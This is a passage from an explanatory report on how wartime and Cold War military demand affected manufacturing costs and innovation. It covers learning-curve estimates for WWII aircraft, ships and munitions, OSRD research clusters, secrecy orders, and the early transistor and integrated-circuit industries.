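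In 1941 contracts began to let the government renegotiate the price after the work was complete, so a firm that cut its costs might have to give up much of the saving. Costs might have fallen faster under other terms. But renegotiation required detailed accounts, which economists now depend on.

### Separating production from time

Lafond and colleagues use a version of Wright's law with a time trend:

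c = c0 · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

As before, Z is cumulative production and b measures how steeply cost falls as it grows. The new term contains t, the time in months, and a, the rate at which cost falls each month whatever the volume produced. The number e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms and comparing each month with the one before gives

change in log c = −a − b × (change in log Z)

In a month when a factory makes very little, Z barely changes, so in the model any fall in cost comes from a. In a month when Z doubles, cost falls by the same a and is also multiplied by 2^(−b). Fitting a straight line through many such months gives b as the slope and a as the intercept. Lafond and colleagues also tested whether a high monthly rate of output itself lowered costs, and found little effect.

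They applied the model to three sets of American records:

- **Labour:** 152 monthly series of the hours needed to make one unit. Of these, 124 come from aircraft plants, 23 from Ford and 5 from shipbuilding.
- **Munitions:** the unit costs of 523 products, from bombers to clothing, at one early and one late date in the war. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives in 2015.
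- **Contract prices:** monthly War Department price indices from January 1942. The main estimate uses seven of them, covering the air forces and six supply services.

For munitions and contract prices, the calculation also needs an estimate of how much factories had made before the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) report in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* that American firms built 62,401 aircraft before the war, equal to 21% of the 296,429 built during it. They therefore assumed that each model began with experience equal to 21% of its wartime output. This is crude, but ignoring earlier production would treat every product as new.

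| Records | Average fall per month | b | Fall for each doubling of cumulative production | a (fall per month from time alone) | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Munitions costs | 0.8% | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The shares in the last column come from the 2020 version of the study. In the 2022 article, Lafond and colleagues still conclude that production experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The article's appendix uses the same average monthly falls, so the shares probably changed little, if at all.

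All three values of b are well below the traditional 0.32, which gives a 20% fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles. On these estimates, an order that doubles cumulative production five times would cut labour hours by 53%, contract prices by 31% and munitions costs by only 17%. With b at 0.32, the cut would be two thirds. When Lafond and colleagues left the time trend out of one version of the labour calculation, they got b = 0.33, almost the same as the traditional value. Some of the reduction usually attributed to cumulative production may therefore be due to the passage of time.

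### What the time trend includes

The time trend includes every improvement that did not depend on a product's own volume, such as better machine tools, new research and methods borrowed from other industries. Wartime spending funded much of this, so the trend does not show the progress that peace would have brought. The estimate of b can also include the effects of research and new machinery that happened to grow along with production. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they acknowledge that this could make both estimates too high. Converting a surge in orders into years gained therefore requires a separate estimate of the peacetime trend.

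The results also vary greatly by product. Prices paid by the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war. American firms had made clothes in huge quantities for decades, so even large military orders added few doublings of cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues left the Quartermaster series out of their main estimate for contract prices, so the 7% figure covers only the other services.

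The contract-price result is sensitive to the assumption that every service had the same time trend. When Lafond and colleagues allowed the trends to differ, the estimated effect of production, b, fell from 0.106 to about zero, though the margin of error is wide enough that the original figure could still be right. The same test left the labour estimate almost unchanged, at 0.210. In another test, they assumed that experience took a month to affect costs, and the labour estimate fell by half, to 0.109, but remained statistically significant.

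The munitions data cover the widest range of products but include only two costs for each, so the estimate has to assume that a and b are the same for a bomb as for a truck. The evidence that production itself lowered costs is strongest for labour hours, and most of the labour figures come from aircraft plants.

### Radio and radar

The Signal Corps bought the army's radio, radar and telephone equipment, so its price index is the closest of these series to a measure of electronics prices. When Lafond and colleagues added a time trend, the estimated effect of experience on Signal Corps prices hardly changed, whereas the estimates for medical and chemical supplies reversed sign. However, with the trend included, the Signal Corps estimate by itself is too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

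The index probably also omits much of the newest equipment, because it excludes goods the Signal Corps bought under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, the usual kind for new products. The munitions data help only a little, as just 23 of the 523 products are communications equipment, and 7 of those are radar.

The estimate of prewar radio production is another problem. Lafond and colleagues put it at about 86,400 sets, compared with some 2.2 million military sets made during the war. This cannot include household radios, because American factories made millions of them a year in the 1930s. The original figure may have been in thousands, which would make it 86.4 million sets. Cumulative production grew about 26-fold during the war if it started from 86,400 sets, but by less than 3% if it started from 86.4 million, in which case experience could explain almost none of the fall in price.

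The right figure depends on how much making household radios helps a factory make military ones, and nobody has measured that. Radar had almost no earlier production to count. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the world made 22 radar sets before 1940, and that the United States made just over 66,000 during the war.

### Aircraft plants working at their limits

Officials favoured the aircraft plants they expected to deliver fastest, so a plant might receive more orders because it was already improving. Ilzetzki finds clear signs of this in traditional studies of learning in aircraft plants, where productivity was often rising before the extra orders arrived.

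To get round the problem, Ilzetzki needed an instrument, something that changed a plant's orders without otherwise affecting its productivity. Ilzetzki chose the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all other plants built in the same month. If commanders decided they needed more bombers, efficient and inefficient bomber plants alike would tend to receive more orders.

The data come from monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces, covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The reports include the hours worked on the last aircraft delivered each month, counting those of subcontractors, so outsourcing could not make a plant look more productive than it was. Ilzetzki used these figures to estimate total factor productivity, measuring output in aircraft rather than dollars and allowing for how intensively each plant used its equipment.

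In the average plant, each 1% increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of 1%. This measure accounts for capital as well as labour, so extra machinery alone should not explain the gain.

The effect was much larger in plants that were already near their limits at the start of the war. Over the year after a rise in demand, their productivity grew 60% to 100% more than that of other plants. Ilzetzki measured these limits in several ways, including the number of shifts, weekly hours per worker and local labour shortages, with similar results.

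A plant with spare capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift. When a plant already runs day and night, each extra aircraft becomes more expensive to build by the old methods, so managers have more reason to reorganise. Within six months of a rise in demand, the busiest plants moved 10% of their production hours to smaller feeder plants, while plants with spare capacity did not outsource more. Plants with high wartime output also obtained more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been running near capacity. The evidence that busy plants adopted production-line methods sooner is weaker because it comes from news reports and company accounts.

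These figures are from the 2023 version of the study. In the version published in 2024, Ilzetzki reaches the same conclusion.

One possible weakness of Ilzetzki's method is that plants making the same type of aircraft sometimes shared knowledge. Douglas and Vega, for example, built the B-17 bomber under licence from Boeing, with Boeing's help. If more production at one plant taught the others something, their productivity could rise without any change in their own orders, and the method would count that as an effect of demand.

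Productivity in manufacturing as a whole was falling at the same time. Field estimates that total factor productivity fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, but by an average of only 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, which implies that manufacturers had regained only about half of the lost productivity by 1948. Records for a single military product don't show the disruption of converting factories to make it.

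### New equipment and cracked hulls in the Liberty ships

American yards completed 2,458 Liberty ships, cargo ships built to a standard design, between December 1941 and December 1944. The labour needed for each ship fell rapidly, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this largely to learning from production. The ships became a standard example of learning by doing.

According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson challenged this view in 2001 with better data on the yards' equipment, finding that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that much of the rise in output per worker came from new capital. At Calship, one of the largest yards, quality also fell as output per worker rose, and more ships developed serious fractures that endangered their crews. New capital, lower quality, and changes in technology and capacity use together account for almost all of the gain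 there.

Wartime demand still had an effect, because the yards would hardly have installed so much equipment without the orders. But studies that look only at labour hours can overstate how far costs fell. A yard that saves labour by buying cranes has to pay for the cranes, and a ship that takes fewer hours to build because the work is worse is not really cheaper.

### The B-17 when orders fell

New equipment explains less of the improvement at Boeing's main Seattle plant, which built 6,981 B-17 bombers. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, reports that the first five aircraft of the main production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, not counting engines and armament. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. The plant was designed to make 75 aircraft a month but made 362 in March 1944. By the end of 1942,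 96% of Boeing's wartime investment in the plant was already in place.

The workers were not becoming more experienced either. Many of the skilled men who had built the early B-17s left for the armed forces or became supervisors, and turnover among their replacements was high. The number of women at the plant rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, so most workers at the plant's peak had been in a factory for only a year or two.

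Mishina concludes that managers had learned how to move aircraft through the building faster. Parts were more accurate, so assembly workers spent less time correcting poor fits. Managers also divided each aircraft into more sections, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The average time an aircraft spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The economist Ross Thomson accepts this explanation for the period after mid-1942, but thinks that new equipment and knowledge from other firms mattered more before then.

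The labor hours needed to build each B-17 rose when Boeing cut production. In April 1944 the company began converting the plant to make parts for the larger B-29, and by December it was delivering only 100 B-17s a month. Each took 21,357 hours, 39% more than in August. Cumulative production was still rising, so under Wright's law the hours should have kept falling.

Mishina compared three measures of experience: the time since production began, cumulative production, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached. The highest monthly output best explained the changes in labour hours, and once Mishina had included it, cumulative production explained nothing more. Mishina calls this "learning by stretching", meaning that a plant improves when it has to make more than it ever has before and improves little by repeating what it can already do.

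The difference matters for how a government places its orders. Under Wright's law, building 1,000 aircraft a year for six years should eventually lower costs as much as building 6,000 in one year. If Mishina is right, the one-year surge would lower costs more. Ilzetzki's finding about plants near their limits also suggests this.

However, the B-17 is one product at one plant. The conversion to the B-29 may have disrupted work and made it look as though learning had stopped. Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 pattern does not hold generally in their data, and the M-20 armoured car is a clear exception. Stretching therefore looks like a real source of improvement, but probably not the only one.

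The B-17 also shows why labour hours fell so much faster than costs. Hours per aircraft fell by 89% between September 1941 and August 1944, but the price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Faster assembly did not reduce the price of materials such as aluminium, which made up most of the cost.

### Fixed designs and changing electronics

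Most of these estimates come from products whose basic design changed little. To keep production lines moving, the Army Air Forces accepted standard aircraft and altered them afterwards at separate centres. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 before mass production began. Its engineers still made more than 1,500 smaller changes, largely in response to problems in combat, but the aircraft stayed essentially the same.

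Electronic designs seldom stay the same for so long, and a factory may lose some of its experience with each new one. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (1999) finds that experience in making commercial aircraft fades over time and that only part of it carries over to the next generation. A study of the Liberty ships cited by Mishina estimated that, a year later, the yards retained only about 3% of what they had learned. Mishina doubts that firms could forget so quickly, and the figure may reflect something the study did not measure. But if even a moderate share of experience is lost with each new design, military orders spread over many short-lived products will lower costs less than the same orders for a single product.

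Measuring the cost of a fixed design can also miss progress, because much of the improvement in electronics comes from replacing a product with one that is smaller, more reliable or more capable. The printed circuits in the mortar fuze, for example, belonged to a new design, so any saving from them would not appear as a fall in the cost of the old one. Unit costs also would not reflect the improvement if a new radar set cost the same as its predecessor but detected aircraft at twice the distance.

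The loss of experience between designs would make the wartime figures too optimistic for electronics, while the hidden progress would make them too pessimistic, and none of these studies shows which error is larger. The estimates are most useful for the labour needed to assemble an established product, but are a poor guide to something like the integrated circuit, which became cheaper largely because engineers kept fitting more components onto each chip.

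## What the Second World War's research left behind and what it held back

The war affected factory costs in electronics, and its research contracts also changed which technologies Americans worked on afterwards and where. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured this change by linking the contracts to patents and following the patent record to 1970.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed 2,254 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Together with the atomic bomb programme and a few smaller sources, these produced 3,137 patented inventions. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share and nearly twice the Cold War peak.

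The government's share was so high partly because other patenting had fallen sharply. Gross reports that total patenting had dropped by nearly half by 1943. If the government's share was near its peak then, privately funded patenting must have fallen by more than half.

### Counties that won research contracts

Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD share, meaning the fraction of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then fitted this equation to clusters with at least one OSRD patent:

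log(patents) = cluster effect + year effect + β × log(OSRD share)

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes national ups and downs. The β for each year measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead of the others since 1930.

β stayed close to zero until 1940, jumped during the war, slipped back, and then rose for two decades. If OSRD had simply picked places that were already growing faster, β would have been rising before the war. Gross and Sampat report that clusters with twice the OSRD share had gained about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They appear to take these percentages directly from β, but a β of 0.3 means that doubling the share raises patenting by 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23.

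The article also compares funded clusters with clusters that had no OSRD patents. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year, although elsewhere the article gives a figure of 60% for the top quarter.

Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home to MIT and its Radiation Laboratory, is the most dramatic case. The Boston area had not been a centre of electronics before the war. From 1941 to 1948 OSRD funded 216 communications patents in the county, 45.5% of the total in that field. Communications patenting, which includes microwave radar, grew nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to its prewar level, but by 1965 it was more than ten times that level. The delay suggests that the wartime patents mattered less than the people and firms that gathered around the laboratories.

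The effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* reports that an earlier version of the study found that the war effort set off growth that widened the gaps between places, but did not create the clusters as such.

Electronics might have boomed in the 1950s without OSRD. Parallel trends before 1940 cannot rule this out, and the main equation does not account for a national boom in one field. However, when Gross and Sampat compared electrical and electronic clusters only with one another, they still found about 40% more patenting by 1970. They also argue that OSRD is less likely to have simply picked industries that would have grown anyway, because it focused on winning the war.

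### Why the effect lasted

Gross and Sampat attribute the extra patents to agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled people to become more productive when they are near others in the same field. The patents did not come mainly from wartime contractors or from inventions that cited OSRD patents. In heavily funded clusters, established local firms patented more, companies moved in from other fields and counties, and new firms appeared. Inventors cited their neighbours' patents more often, and the largest company's share of local patents fell.

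Continued government funding is an alternative explanation, since the Cold War sent a great deal of research money to the same places. Gross and Sampat found similar effects in clusters with high and low levels of government-funded patenting after the war. But their test covers only research funding and not government purchases, so it would miss a firm that moved to Boston to sell equipment to the air force and paid for its own research.

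Universities seem to have reinforced the growth. The effect was about twice as large in counties with a leading university, but still substantial elsewhere.

In *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, Gross and Roche (2024) connect wartime radar research with the industries that followed. They matched researchers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory to their patents by hand. Many of the MIT laboratory's working relationships with companies and the armed forces continued in peacetime. Radar research was also exceptionally well funded, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from coordination and how much from money.

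Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that OSRD concentrated research in big business and a handful of universities, and often let contractors keep their patents. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would spread money widely and keep the resulting patents in public hands. Vannevar Bush wanted scientists to direct the money to the best researchers. The foundation that Congress created in 1950 was closer to Bush's plan, but it was small, and by then the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, though they cannot tell whether spreading the money more widely would have helped or hurt the war effort.

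### Did the country invent more?

Comparing places cannot show whether the nation as a whole gained. Suppose two counties each produce 100 patents a year, and then twenty engineers, who each produce one patent a year, move from the first to the second. The second county now produces 50% more than the first, but the national total has not changed. Something like this may have happened, because patenting declined after the war in clusters with only a little OSRD funding.

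The same problem affects the evidence on jobs. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents in a given branch of electrical manufacturing had about 90% more workers in that branch than counties without them. Gross and Sampat caution that they have no prewar employment figures for this comparison and cannot separate new jobs from jobs taken from other counties.

Comparing patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France gets closer to measuring the national effect of wartime research funding. In the technologies where the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had been most active, patenting grew over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries, relative to technologies OSRD had not funded. At the US patent office, American inventors' patenting in these fields grew nearly 80% more than foreign inventors' did.

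This is good evidence that American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that total invention rose, because the comparison is between fields. If engineers had left furniture-making machinery for radar, the loss in one field would have made the gain in the other look larger. Britain and France were not peacetime comparisons either, since Britain had its own large radar programme and Germany had occupied France.

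None of these results shows how many years were gained. In 1946 MIT said its five years of radar development had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years", which implies a gain of twenty. Like Squier's claim about radio valves, this came from the organisation that had done the work. Several countries had radar by 1939, so a twenty-year gain is implausible for radar as a whole, though the gain may have been considerable for microwave components.

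### Field's case against wartime production

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that war production had permanently raised American productivity, since manufacturers kept using the methods they had learned: "People do not forget." Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, replies that much of what they had learned was no longer useful. Manufacturers had achieved low costs for ships, bombers and anti-aircraft guns through enormous production runs, most of which ended by August 1945.

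Field tests Gordon's claim by comparing 1941 with 1948. In 1941 the economy was approaching full employment, but less than 5% of 1940–45 military spending came before Pearl Harbor. By 1948 factories had returned to civilian work and unemployment was 3.8%. The comparison therefore leaves out the wartime peak and measures what remained afterwards.

Field calculates the growth of total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output, giving them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. From 1941 to 1948, manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year, hours worked by 1.94% and capital by 3.90%:

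1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 3.90) = −0.55% a year

| Period | Growth of total factor productivity in US manufacturing, per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 5.12% |
| 1929–1941 | 3.25% |
| 1941–1948 | −0.55% |
| 1949–1973 | 1.49% |

The estimated fall is sensitive to the data. Field's estimates have ranged from −0.35% in 2011 to −1.4% in the 2023 study, and the figure above would be zero if capital had grown by about 2.1% a year instead of 3.9%. The slowdown is much more certain, because even zero growth would be far below the rate of the 1930s.

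The war's share of the slowdown is harder to estimate, because productivity growth was already declining between the 1920s and the 1930s. If manufacturing productivity had grown from 1941 at only its later rate of 1.49% a year, it would have been about 15% higher in 1948 than it was. At the 1929–41 rate, it would have been 30% higher. Field points out that anyone who still thinks the war helped must argue that productivity would have been even lower without it.

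Productivity in the private economy outside farming still rose by 1.29% a year from 1941 to 1948. The main contributors were shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, all of which had been short of new capital during the war. Some wartime innovations had little value once the shortages ended. For example, builders who could not get structural steel had learned to support factory roofs with specially dried timber.

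### The factories that remained

The government left behind a great deal of industrial plant. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) puts wartime investment in industrial facilities at about $26 billion, more than 65% of it federal money. Estimates of how much was useful in peacetime range from 15% to 75%.

Some places benefited for decades from wartime factories. Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, studied large factories that the government built away from the main industrial centres, largely for security. The choice among suitable places was close to arbitrary, and the counties that got a factory had looked much like the others before the war. Afterwards they had more manufacturing and higher wages. Men born there in the 18 years before the war later earned about $1,200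 a year more, in 2020 dollars, than men from similar counties without one. Men from poorer families gained the most. The gains came mostly from better jobs near home, since boys who were younger when the factory arrived did not benefit more. The published version of the study (Garin and Rothbaum, 2025) also finds large and lasting local effects.

Garin and Rothbaum say their results cannot settle whether the country as a whole gained, because some of the growth might otherwise have happened elsewhere. Jaworski and Yang try to answer that question with a model in which people move between counties, counties trade, and industries benefit from clustering. They estimate that a new war plant raised local manufacturing productivity by about 10%, then remove this effect from the model to see how the rest of the country changes.

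On this calculation, the war plants raised national welfare by 0.581%, with regional gains ranging from 0.276% in the South to 0.815% in the Northeast. The result barely changes when Jaworski and Yang alter their assumptions about trade. It depends much more on the local estimate, which was roughly −20% until they adjusted for prewar differences between counties. Garin and Rothbaum's more carefully matched comparison also finds local gains, which makes the adjusted, positive estimate more credible.

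The model includes neither investment nor new technology, so the 0.6% is the gain before subtracting the cost of the plants or the value of what the same workers and steel might have produced instead. Even so, it is small compared with the slowdown Field describes, though a factory could still make a large difference to a single county in Nebraska.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

Many inventors outside OSRD's network lost the use of their own work. Congress authorised secrecy orders in July 1940. Patent examiners forwarded applications that might affect national defence to reviewers from four agencies. If any one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office suspended the application and forbade the inventor to disclose it. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer their work to the government and hope for compensation later.

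The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, and its priorities were much the same as OSRD's. From 1942 to 1944, it kept secret a quarter to a third of applications in the broad class that covers computers and communications, including radar. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, mostly for nuclear inventions.

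The mass release helped Gross measure the effect of secrecy. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 typically stayed secret for years longer than one from 1945. Gross could therefore compare long and short periods of secrecy, while adjusting for ordinary differences between patents filed in different years. Comparing secret patents with public ones would have been misleading, because officials tended to hide the more important inventions.

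Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited later. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than permanently preventing it. Gross found no such effect for OSRD contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and others who needed them. Secrecy may have helped OSRD's network gain an advantage over those outside it.

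Small firms and those without government contracts were more likely to abandon the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they stopped inventing, because large firms are usually the quickest to replace patents with trade secrets, but small firms reacted most.

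Gross measured commercial use by searching five editions of Du Pont's product catalogue for 572 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of chemical patents filed during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had gone. This suggests that secrecy kept new products from Du Pont's customers for a few years, although another company may have sold them something similar in the meantime.

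### Television on hold

The war held back television, a civilian product that was just reaching the market. Britain had a regular public service from 1936, but the BBC shut it down on 1 September 1939 and did not resume it until June 1946. In the United States commercial broadcasts began in July 1941, but the government halted production of civilian radio and television sets the following spring. Only a few thousand homes had a television by then. A handful of stations stayed on the air for a few hours a week.

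War work also improved television. The much more sensitive camera tube that RCA developed for guided weapons let studios work with less light. Radar gave manufacturers experience in making cathode-ray tubes, which televisions used as screens. American factories made a few thousand sets in 1946 and around seven million in 1950.

The production ban lasted about four years, but it probably delayed television in America by somewhat less than that, because sales had already been slow and the better equipment helped the industry grow faster after the ban ended. The loss is clearer for Britain, which already had a working service.

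Car making was a much larger industry, and it stopped too. In 1939, car makers used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber. When they converted to military work, they stopped learning how to make cars more cheaply. Field thinks the usual accounts of wartime learning leave out this loss.

### Do the two sides conflict?

Gross and Sampat's findings are largely compatible with Field's. Patents measure invention in particular areas of technology, while Field's productivity figures cover all of manufacturing. Electronics was a small part of manufacturing in 1948, so even rapid progress there could not have offset much disruption in cars, machinery and steel. The dates also differ, because Field's main comparison ends in 1948, after the patenting surge had faded and before Middlesex County's second rise began.

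The two studies also concern different kinds of spending. OSRD's spending equaled roughly 0.3% of the more than $180 billion the United States spent on munitions. It is quite possible that the research brought useful technology forward while the much larger production effort held civilian industry back.

Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research may help explain the rapid growth of the American economy after the war. But Field's figures offer little support for this, because manufacturing productivity grew less than half as fast from 1949 to 1973 as from 1929 to 1941. Gross and Sampat could reply that many benefits of electronics went to industries that bought the equipment, such as the telephone industry, or took the form of better products that the statistics missed. Neither study measures how fast productivity would have grown after 1949 without the wartime research.

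## Transistors and integrated circuits under military purchase, 1947–1970

American laboratories had learned to purify germanium and silicon through radar research, but the transistor came from a telephone company, AT&T. The company expected long-distance traffic to outgrow its valves and relays, because it would have needed huge numbers of them. Mervin Kelly of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories had begun a solid-state physics programme in the 1930s to look for a replacement, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011).

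In December 1947 the Bell physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two closely spaced metal points into a piece of germanium. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* explains that a current through one point made the germanium beneath the other conduct better, so a weak signal could control a stronger one. The transistor did the same job as a triode but needed no vacuum and had no filament to burn out.

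Even without Bell's work, the army might soon have had a transistor. The Army Signal Corps had kept funding the Purdue University group that worked on germanium for radar. Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps recalled telling William Shockley, a leading member of the Bell team, in June 1948 that Purdue had not found the transistor effect but was probably only six months away. If Zahl was right, Purdue would have had a transistor around the end of 1948, so AT&T's private programme brought the invention forward by about a year. Zahl's estimate was a guess, and only his recollection supports it, but Bell's managers did regard Purdue as a serious rival.

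Bell feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor. It told the military about the device only a week before the public announcement on 30 June 1948 (Slomovic, *Anteing Up*, 1988). The military did not ask for secrecy.

### Paying for transistor factories

Early transistors were expensive and hard to make, and few civilians wanted them. By 1952 Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and a few other firms had made about 90,000 of the original type, mostly for the military, according to the online history History of Computer Communications. The industry had made only about a million germanium transistors by 1954. Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* reports that the only consumer products using them were a few hearing aids, whose owners saved enough on batteries to justify the price.

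Military money went into factories as well as research. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. It also helped pay for large factories, including a Western Electric plant in Pennsylvania. In 1956 the Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving transistor production. The government paid for the engineering, while the twelve firms involved paid for their own buildings and equipment.

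The armed forces also paid to spread what Bell had learned. Mowery, drawing on a 1985 study by the historian Thomas Misa, describes a symposium at Bell in September 1951 for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military then distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings. A second symposium, in 1952, taught production methods to firms that had paid a $25,000 licence fee. Much of this advice was soon out of date because it concerned the original transistor, which Shockley's sturdier junction transistor was about to replace.

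Antitrust pressure, as well as military pressure, helped the technology spread. The Justice Department's 1949 antitrust suit against AT&T gave the company reason to avoid looking like a monopolist. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T agreed to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

Military demand had a lasting effect on transistor materials by giving manufacturers more reason to master silicon early. Silicon transistors worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones, which mattered in missiles and aircraft. When Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors in 1954, they cost $23.95 each, compared with $3.56 for germanium, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The armed forces were willing to pay the difference. Silicon did not overtake germanium in production until 1966, but its stable oxide layer later made it the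 better material for integrated circuits.

By the mid-1950s, civilians were buying most transistors and related devices. The federal government bought 38% of American semiconductors by value in 1955 and 45% in 1959. Military buyers paid about twice as much per device as private ones. If all federal buyers paid that premium, they bought only about 23% of the devices in 1955 and 29% in 1959. Manufacturers therefore gained most of their production experience in those years from civilian orders.

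The government's research money and its orders went to different firms. In 1959 new entrants such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors, but made 63% of the industry's sales. Mowery argues that government purchases, often from new firms, shaped the industry at least as much as research funding did.

### Four military schemes for smaller electronics

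Transistors were more reliable than valves, but military equipment was becoming more complex. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (1965) reports that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17. Every component had to be joined to others by hand or machine, and both the components and the joints failed. The armed forces paid for several solutions in the 1950s.

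| Scheme | Sponsor | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkertoy, about $5 million, 1950–53 | Navy | Machines assembled stacks of small parts with a valve on top | Transistors made it obsolete |
| Micro-module, $26 million, 1957–63 | Army, mainly at RCA | Similar stacks containing transistors | Still had separate parts and many joints |
| Thin film, from 1957 | Army and navy | Parts deposited as films on an inert base | Transistors had to be added separately |
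| Molecular electronics, from 1959 | Air force, at Westinghouse | One solid block did the work of a whole circuit, without matching it part for part | Nobody had a general way to design the blocks |

The air force took the biggest technical risk. It put $2 million of emergency money into molecular electronics and planned to spend it in ten months at a single company, Westinghouse. Scientists and a Defense Department advisory group objected that the plan was based on abstract requirements rather than scientific fact. Westinghouse did produce working circuits, including a phonograph amplifier in 1960, but the industry adopted a simpler idea.

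The idea behind the integrated circuit was to keep the ordinary parts of a circuit but make them all from one piece of semiconductor. In 1952, Geoffrey Dummer, who worked at a British government radar laboratory, proposed building electronics as a solid block without connecting wires. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments later realised that resistors and capacitors could be made from the same material as transistors. Working without government funding, he demonstrated a circuit on a single bar of germanium on 12 September 1958.

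Kilby had made the circuit by hand. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild filed a patent on a version that could be mass-produced with a method Fairchild had developed for transistors. In this planar process, workers grow a layer of oxide on a wafer, a thin slice of silicon, and use a photographic mask to open tiny windows in the oxide. They let impurities seep through the windows to form the parts, then lay metal over the oxide to connect the parts. The same steps make many copies of the circuit at once on a single wafer.

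In the foreword to the air force's report, General Bernard Schriever gives the military too much credit for the origin of integrated circuits, attributing their "birth and explosive growth" to Defense Department policy, air force management and the response of industry. The air force gave Texas Instruments a development contract worth $1.15 million only after its engineers had seen Kilby's working models, and by the report's own account, Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support. A 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, found that substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

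But there was military demand for electronics when Kilby and Noyce did their work. Slomovic reports that Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind when Kilby began. Mowery thinks the company saw the commercial potential from the start, but compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that led it to risk its own money. The failed schemes may have helped by making that prospect obvious. Fairchild had developed the planar process for a transistor market in which the government accounted for nearly half of sales.

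### What Minuteman II and Apollo changed

At first, private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits, which were slow, replaced only a few parts each, and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. To win over doubters, Texas Instruments and the air force demonstrated a small computer in 1961 in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

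Two decisions in 1962 brought integrated circuits into large-scale production. NASA announced that the computer guiding its Apollo spacecraft to the moon would use them. The air force then chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile that had to fly further than its predecessor without losing payload or reliability. Making the electronics lighter was easier than developing new rocket engines. Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 special circuits for the missile, and Westinghouse also designed some.

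By 1965 the Minuteman II missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits. Apollo used about 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. Federal purchases of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1965 came to $111 million.

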